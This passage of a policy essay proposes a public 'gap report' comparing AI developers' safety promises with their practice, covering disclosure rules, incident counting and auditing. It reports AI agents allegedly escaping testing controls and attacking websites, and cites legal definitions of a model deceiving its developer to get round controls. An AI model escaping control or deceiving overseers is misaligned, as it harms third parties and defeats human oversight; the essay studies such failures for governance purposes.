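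| Safeguard failure rate | % of test attacks that succeed, time the testers had, % of harmless requests refused | Every major model, and after large changes to safeguards | Overall rates: public. Details: auditor | Ambition and implementation |
| Security of model weights | Level on a published scale, such as RAND's | Every six months | Level: public. Evidence: auditor | Ambition and implementation |
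| Incidents | Number by severity, hours of AI activity monitored | Quarterly, and within days if serious | Totals: public. Individual reports: regulator | Implementation |
| Exceptions to the safety framework | Number, clause waived, days in force | Quarterly | Regulator at once, public after six months | Implementation |
| Safety staff | Full-time posts, % of technical staff | Yearly | Public | Implementation if the developer promised a level, otherwise the projection |
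| Computing power for safety | % of all computing power used for research | Yearly | Public, to the nearest 5% | Implementation if the developer promised a level, otherwise the projection |

An auditor would measure the disclosure gap by comparing the published figures with the company's own records, rather than taking it from any single row.

Some of the data are useful only in combination. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 1 March, finishes testing it on 10 March and releases it on 1 April. The public dates show that testing came before release, but readers also need the internal date to see that staff used the model for nine days before testing finished. This matters if the framework requires tests before wide internal use.

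Developers would also have to disclose how many hours of AI activity they monitored, so that incident totals can be converted to rates. A developer with 80 incidents in 40 million hours has 2 per million hours, while one with 5 incidents in 1 million hours has 5 per million. The first developer has the lower rate despite reporting 16 times as many incidents. Comparing rates is still unfair if one company's monitoring catches a larger share of incidents, so the auditor would have to check how much each company's monitoring catches.

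Exceptions should have their own row because a waiver can otherwise go undisclosed. If a senior manager lets a team skip a test for two weeks, the company may record this as following its process, and an outsider would see neither the missed test nor the permission to miss it.

The figures for staff and computing power are the weakest in the table. They measure effort rather than protection, and a company can raise them by relabelling other work as safety work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions better is both safety work and product improvement. The publisher would have to define "safety" narrowly and keep the definition fixed, or treat these figures only as rough clues to whether a safeguard will be ready in time.

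### What the rules already require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law also requires publication of the model's release date. A developer can put all of this in a system card.

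Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through public records requests. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that developers send them every three months. But the law lets a developer set another "reasonable schedule", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators.

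Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The time runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- access to or theft of model weights, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
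- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a developer could lose control of its models many times in a year and have nothing to report. From January 2027, the office will publish yearly summaries of the reports it receives, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The summaries will be anonymous, so they cannot provide figures for individual companies.

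Whistleblowers are another source of information. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. This part of the law does not cover an engineer on another team who sees the same problem, and legislators removed its protection for contractors before the bill passed.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought most of its duties into line with California's. The Act still differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and in creating an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will publish its own yearly reports.

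The European Union asks for more information, but most of it is not made public. Companies that sign the Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. The report explains how the company tested the model, which safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies publish summaries only where doing so would help others to assess or reduce the risk.

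The Code gives a company two days to report a serious incident that disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach counts even if nobody is hurt, so the Code covers some incidents that California's law misses. It is less clear how far the Code covers a model that a company is still testing and has not put on the European market. The Code binds only the companies that signed it, and Meta refused to sign. Providers that did not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show this in a different way.

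The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary. Since April 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' answers to the framework's questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems and invest in safety research. The answers are easy to find, but companies describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD does not verify what they write. Few answers contain figures that a gap report could use.

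The next table compares these rules with the data a gap report needs. "Nobody" means that developers don't have to give the information to anyone routinely, though a regulator might still be able to request it.

| Data | SB 53 (and the RAISE Act from 2027) | EU Code of Practice | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Public, in summary | Regulator, in detail | Public, in general terms |
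| Date of first internal use | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Thresholds judged to be met | Public, in summary | Regulator | Public, in general terms |
| Safeguard coverage and failure rates | Nobody | Regulator, without a standard unit | Nobody |
| Security of model weights | Practices public, level to nobody | Regulator | Public, in general terms |
| Incidents | Regulator, if they meet the definition. Anonymous summaries public | Regulator, if serious | Nobody |
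| Exceptions granted | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Safety staff and computing power | Nobody | No standard figures | Public, in words |

The largest gaps in the data concern internal use and exceptions. A company under pressure to finish a model could most easily cut corners there, because no customer would notice. Each developer also chooses its own tests, so regulators in Brussels may be unable to compare two developers' evidence about safeguards, even if it is excellent.

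### California's complaint and the number of incidents

In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for its records on the Hugging Face attack, including any internal investigation (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions.

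In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI "recently admitted" to their office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's press release gives the number as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) gives the same number.

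If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its incidents and left out more than 50. But no court has tested either figure, and Bonta has an interest in making the difference look large. An admission by OpenAI would be strong evidence for the higher figure because it would go against the company's interests, but the public has only the state's account of what OpenAI admitted.

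OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that he added that the company takes the problem seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a process for disclosing incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing controls* (J News Network, 2026). He did not dispute or explain the two figures in these remarks, and OpenAI had not yet filed a response in court.

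The figures could differ for innocent reasons. "Losing control" might include anything from a brief, harmless lapse to the July attack, and OpenAI might have published only the more serious cases. One public report might also cover several events. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that one of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved 27 summaries that a model had written of its own work. (This 27 has no apparent connection with the 27 in the lawsuit.) The summaries could count as one incident or as 27, so a total means little until someone sets a rule for counting incidents.

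Publication delays might also explain part of the difference. The process OpenAI announced in September allows six working days to publish a straightforward case and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer, and security or legal duties can delay publication further. Some of the missing incidents may still have been awaiting publication in November, but delays are less likely to explain missing incidents from early in the year.

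The September disclosures also show why a record needs several dates. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described the six reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin reported that the earliest incident happened in October, about 11 months before publication. Both could be true if OpenAI found the October incident much later. A gap report should record when an incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the public, because the delay before discovery measures monitoring and the delay between discovery and disclosure measures openness.

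Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI refused to give them detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted letters. If so, even an investigator with legal powers could not sort the 80 incidents by severity. The total came from an investigation of one company after a public attack. None of the reporting rules would have produced it, and no comparable figure exists for OpenAI's competitors.

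The count might be too low as well. An auditor could estimate how many incidents a company has missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the company's monitoring found 60 incidents in a quarter. The auditor searches the same records separately and finds 40, of which 30 are already on the company's list. The company therefore caught 30 of the auditor's 40, or 75%. If it caught 75% of all incidents, the true total is:

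60 / 0.75 = 80

Together the two searches found 70 different incidents, so about 10 were missed by both. The estimate assumes the searches are independent. If some incidents are hard for anyone to spot, both searches will tend to miss them and the true total will be higher than 80.

Bonta's lawyers have now used OpenAI's own count against it, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents. Aviation adopted a partial solution decades ago, under which US pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they promptly report it to a confidential NASA scheme. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for incidents that a company finds and reports itself, as long as it did not cause them deliberately or hide them first. The protection should probably not cover serious harm to outsiders, since the victims have a claim to compensation.

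### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A list of attacks that get past a filter would help attackers, and details of a company's defences would help thieves. Rivals could use the date of first internal use to guess when a new model will arrive. How a company divides its computing power can reveal which research it considers most promising.

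California's legislators accepted much of this argument. To meet opponents' concerns, they removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and kept only the confidential summaries. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm. Developers may still redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those protections allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

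Most of the objections apply to publishing details, not totals. Knowing that a filter stopped 93% of attacks in a 200-hour test gives an attacker little help, but seeing the 7% that succeeded would help a lot. Security levels are harder, because publishing a low one could attract thieves. But the most capable thieves can probably judge a company's defences already, and customers and governments have a strong interest in knowing if those defences are weak. A company could have a short private period to fix a serious weakness before its new level becomes public.

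California's summaries will combine incidents from different companies. If five developers reported 12 incidents between them, one might have had all 12, but the other four would share the blame. A gap report should instead combine each company's incidents over a quarter and sort them into a few levels of severity. This would keep the details of each incident confidential but show which company had the problem.

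Delayed disclosure works well for information that quickly loses its value to rivals. Six months after a company starts using a model internally, it has often released or replaced the model, so rivals learn little from the start date. Google's security researchers similarly give a software maker 90 days, in most cases, to fix a flaw before they publish it. The deadline needs to be fixed in advance, because if a company could ask for more time whenever publication would be inconvenient, the most embarrassing facts would take the longest to appear.

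Some information should never become public, including instructions that a model gave for making a weapon. A confidential audit is most useful for such information. The auditor would read the full records and publish only whether each of the company's figures was accurate, inaccurate or impossible to verify. The auditor could check the unredacted documents that SB 53 requires companies to keep, but the law does not give anyone a general right to conduct such an audit. Whether the company can refuse access matters more than whether the auditor is a public body or a private firm.

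An auditor would not have to read everything. Suppose a company claims that it tested every model version before internal use, but in fact skipped the test for 5% of them. If the auditor picks n versions at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a company skipped tests on 5% of its model versions, an auditor who checked 59 versions at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped test. If the company skipped only 1%, the auditor would need to check about 299 versions for the same chance. Random checks can therefore reveal habitual skipping but are likely to miss a single serious exception, which is another reason to require companies to report exceptions and to protect employees who reveal them. The auditor must also choose the sample from a complete list, because a company could easily pass by leaving untested models off it.

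Confidential checks require the public to trust the auditor. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, had to accept its conclusion without seeing most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A confidential check is still better than relying on the company's word, provided the auditor says which conclusions rest on hidden evidence and can publicly object if the company redacts too much.

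The objection that disclosure is expensive is easier to answer, because large developers already collect most of these figures to run their businesses, and SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million could exempt smaller ones. Secrecy may also matter less than companies think. OpenAI and Anthropic both published pretraining loss figures they had kept secret when they wanted to influence the debate about limits. A developer that can publish such figures to support its own argument has a weaker case for withholding how many times it waived its safety rules.

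## Who would publish the report and how developers might respond

Even with good data, someone would have to calculate the gap, publish it and stand by it when a company objected. UNEP's report is a useful model because governments have objected to it too.

### How UNEP produces its report

UNEP publishes the Emissions Gap Report, but dozens of scientists from universities and research institutes write most of each edition. UNEP's climate centre in Copenhagen coordinates them, and a steering committee of researchers, officials and staff from other UN bodies oversees the process. UNEP shows the method and preliminary findings to the governments the report discusses so that they can comment.

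The authors don't have to accept those comments. Governments have more power at the IPCC, where their delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. That makes the summaries harder for a government to disown later, but it also lets a delegation hold out for softer wording.

In 2025, after the formal comment period had ended, the United States asked UNEP to remove US data from the report. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, called this "obviously impossible" because all countries share one atmosphere. UNEP kept the data and added a footnote recording that the United States did not support the report, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

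UNEP could refuse partly because researchers can estimate US emissions without the government's help. UNEP's independence is limited, though, because most of its budget comes from voluntary contributions and a government that dislikes the report can give less. The publisher of an AI report would be in a weaker position, because a developer could respond to a bad score by withholding the next year's data, which nobody else would have. The publisher would need a legal right to the data, or at least a rule, announced in advance, for scoring developers that stop cooperating.

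### Possible publishers

No existing organisation combines good access to data with independence and international standing.

| Publisher | Access to data | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Outside experts write it, with advice from government nominees | High among governments |
| Government AI institutes | Early access to some models, by agreement | Depends on the government of the day | High at home, lower abroad |
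| Non-profits | From public documents to access inside a company | Varies with funding and campaigning | Mixed |
| Academic groups | Mostly public documents | High | Good, but projects often end |
| Planned industry body | Potentially the best | Low if developers fund and run it | Not yet established |

The International AI Safety Report looks most like UNEP's report, but it summarises research and does not score companies. The UN also has a new 40-member scientific panel on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise its work. They might decline to set a required level of safety for the same reason. UNEP avoids this problem because governments have already agreed on a temperature goal.

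Government institutes can see more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and Arvind Raman was named to succeed him (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). In June, an executive order had set up a separate scheme for early access to models, led by other agencies. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether CAISI's testing would connect to that scheme. A yearly gap report needs a publisher that can apply the same method through several changes of government.

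Some non-profits may soon have better access than the institutes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether the company keeps its commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Such access is close to what an assessor would need to measure an implementation gap, but a company that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it.

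Developers might also choose lenient evaluators. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed legally requiring developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A separate system would rate the evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping". A non-profit's opinions can be a problem too, as critics of the Future of Life Institute's panel have argued. University researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, but they get little credit for repeating a measurement every year.

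The best arrangement would probably divide the work. A group of universities and non-profits that take no money from developers could choose the method and write the report. Embedded evaluators could verify the data under a law that guarantees their access. Developers could comment on drafts and correct errors, as governments do at UNEP, but should have no vote on the scores or the required level.

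### The industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body in July 2026, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his version as funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. It would begin with voluntary reviews of AI models before release, which could later become a condition for selling them.

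OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing such a body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

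The plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without that plan and hoped to launch their safety group by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that its enforcement powers were still undecided. The group does not appear to have launched by early December.

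The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have some functions that overlap with those of a gap report. It would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The planners had not decided whether the organization would test models itself or how it would divide testing with CAISI. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models.

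On 29 September, Meta did sign a separate White House accord, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including reviews by outsiders and supervision by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It adds six sets of promises for an assessor to track but sets no penalty for breaking them.

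The comparison with FINRA makes the planned body sound stronger than it is. US brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator must approve most of its rules. An AI body without compulsory membership or federal oversight would be easier to ignore. It could still greatly help a gap report by defining terms such as "incident" and "safeguard failure" for the whole industry. It should not set the required level, because its founders would then decide how safe they have to be.

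### Why publishing a gap might change conduct

A published gap could affect a developer's reputation with the people it wants to hire. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". His account is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, but he offers no data and it makes his own company look good.

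Comparison with peers can also help managers who don't know they are behind. A security chief who can show that four competitors have better protection has a stronger case for a larger budget. Regulators could use the gap to decide which companies to inspect first, and investors could ask about it before buying shares. Investors may put little pressure on developers, though, since companies that missed their 2020 climate targets suffered no significant fall in share price on average.

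Publication also doesn't make a company fix the problems an assessor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" without other measures to support it, including a duty to correct failures (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

### Evidence from climate reporting and corporate ratings

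The best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from rules that applied to only some companies. In 2013, the UK began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, before and after the change, and found that the UK companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. All the companies already had to report emissions from their industrial sites under Europe's carbon market, so the researchers had reliable figures for both groups. Publishing the total more prominently seems to have made a difference even though much of the information was already public.

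This design assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the rule. Britain also introduced an extra carbon price for power generation in 2013, which could make disclosure look more effective than it was.

Tomar (2023) studied a US programme that required large industrial facilities to report their emissions, and found that emissions fell 7.9% after the government published the data. Managers appear to have used the figures to compare their facilities with competitors'. This supports the argument about peers and is encouraging for AI, because the effect did not depend on customers reading the reports.

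Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied the same US programme by comparing power plants that had to report with smaller plants that did not. The reporting plants cut their emission rates by about 7%, but companies that owned both kinds moved some of their emissions to the plants that did not have to report. If the report on AI developers covered only public releases, a developer could similarly improve the safeguards on its public models while using riskier models internally.

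Ratings can also prompt improvement. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied what happened when a rating agency began assessing the environmental records of many more companies. Companies that received poor ratings later improved more than the others, especially where improvement was cheap or the benefits were likely to be large. A gap report might therefore have the most effect on a developer with an embarrassing weakness that is easy to fix, such as a missing system card. It might have much less effect on weight security, which is expensive.

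Ratings are confusing when the raters disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues, and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A company with a bad score from one agency could often point to a better score from another. AI developers can already do this, since Meta ranks above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study and below it in the Future of Life Institute's index.

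Studies of restaurant hygiene grades show how easily researchers can mistake a coincidence for an effect. Los Angeles began making restaurants display grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that this result did not hold with better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions before the grades appeared, so some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

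Nobody appears to have shown that UNEP's report reduced emissions. It covers the whole world, so there are no countries outside it to serve as a comparison. Climate policies have improved since 2010, but solar panels and batteries have also become much cheaper. The studies of companies are better evidence, although they mostly concern emissions already measured in a standard way.

For AI, the closest evidence is about transparency. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers started asking developers to submit information, and many disclosed things they had not published before. This made developers more transparent but does not show that any model became safer. The average fell to about 41 in the December 2025 edition, but that edition used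 different indicators and included different companies, so its average isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The publisher of a gap report could get better evidence of the report's effect by at first publishing only some of the scores, chosen at random. Suppose it measures 40 safety practices at each developer and publishes the scores for 20 of them in the first year. If the published scores rise by 12 points and the confidential ones by 4, publication probably explains much of the 8-point difference. Part of the difference might arise because developers neglected the practices they did not expect to see published. The publisher should therefore keep the list secret until the first scores appear and watch for confidential scores that fall.

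### Promising less to score better

Developers could respond to a gap report by promising less, writing vaguer clauses or improving only what the publisher scores. Several have already weakened their frameworks, but they did so without a gap report and mostly cited competition or experience with the old rules. Their revisions show that developers can easily lower a promise, but not that measurement would cause more of them to do it.

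A clearer example of improving only the score comes from medicine. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. An AI developer could similarly train its filter on the publisher's test questions. The publisher could limit this by keeping the questions secret and changing them every year, except for a few it reuses to check whether scores are comparable across years.

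The law can add to the incentive to promise less, because under California's SB 53 a large developer can be fined for violating its own framework. Suppose a developer's forecast of the share of dangerous requests its filter will block next year follows a bell curve with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose also that the fine is $1 million, the regulator detects half of all violations, and an independent body has set the required level at 99%.

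| | Promise 95% | Promise 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the promise | about 95% | about 5% |
| Expected fine | about $475,000 | about $25,000 |
| Ambition gap | 4 points | 14 points |
| Expected total gap | 9 points | 9 points |

The weaker promise saves the company about $450,000 without changing the filter. That is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and the bad publicity from a violation might matter more. But a stronger promise may benefit the company so little that even a small legal risk discourages it. Climate negotiators had a similar concern in Paris. They left countries free to miss their NDCs partly because binding targets might have led to weaker pledges or fewer participants.

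Removing the penalty would make promises less reliable, so it is better to penalize weak promises too. The publisher could do this by scoring ambition separately and using the total gap as the headline figure for each measure. A developer that lowered its promise would then worsen its ambition score without improving its headline figure.

Vague promises need a similar rule. If a framework calls for "adequate" filtering, which could mean anything from 60% to 95%, the publisher should use 60% to calculate the ambition gap. The gap would then be 39 points, and the developer could cut it to 4 by committing to 95% in writing.

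Legislators could set a minimum that every framework must meet, with full penalties for falling short of it. For promises above the minimum, they could reduce the fine if a developer made a serious effort, missed its target and promptly reported the failure. This would protect companies that aim high and are honest about falling short, which some observers worried that penalising OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex would not do. Developers might respond by making grand promises they had no intention of keeping, so the reduction should apply only to a developer that can show it had a plan and staff assigned to the work, and it should lapse if the developer repeatedly misses the same target.
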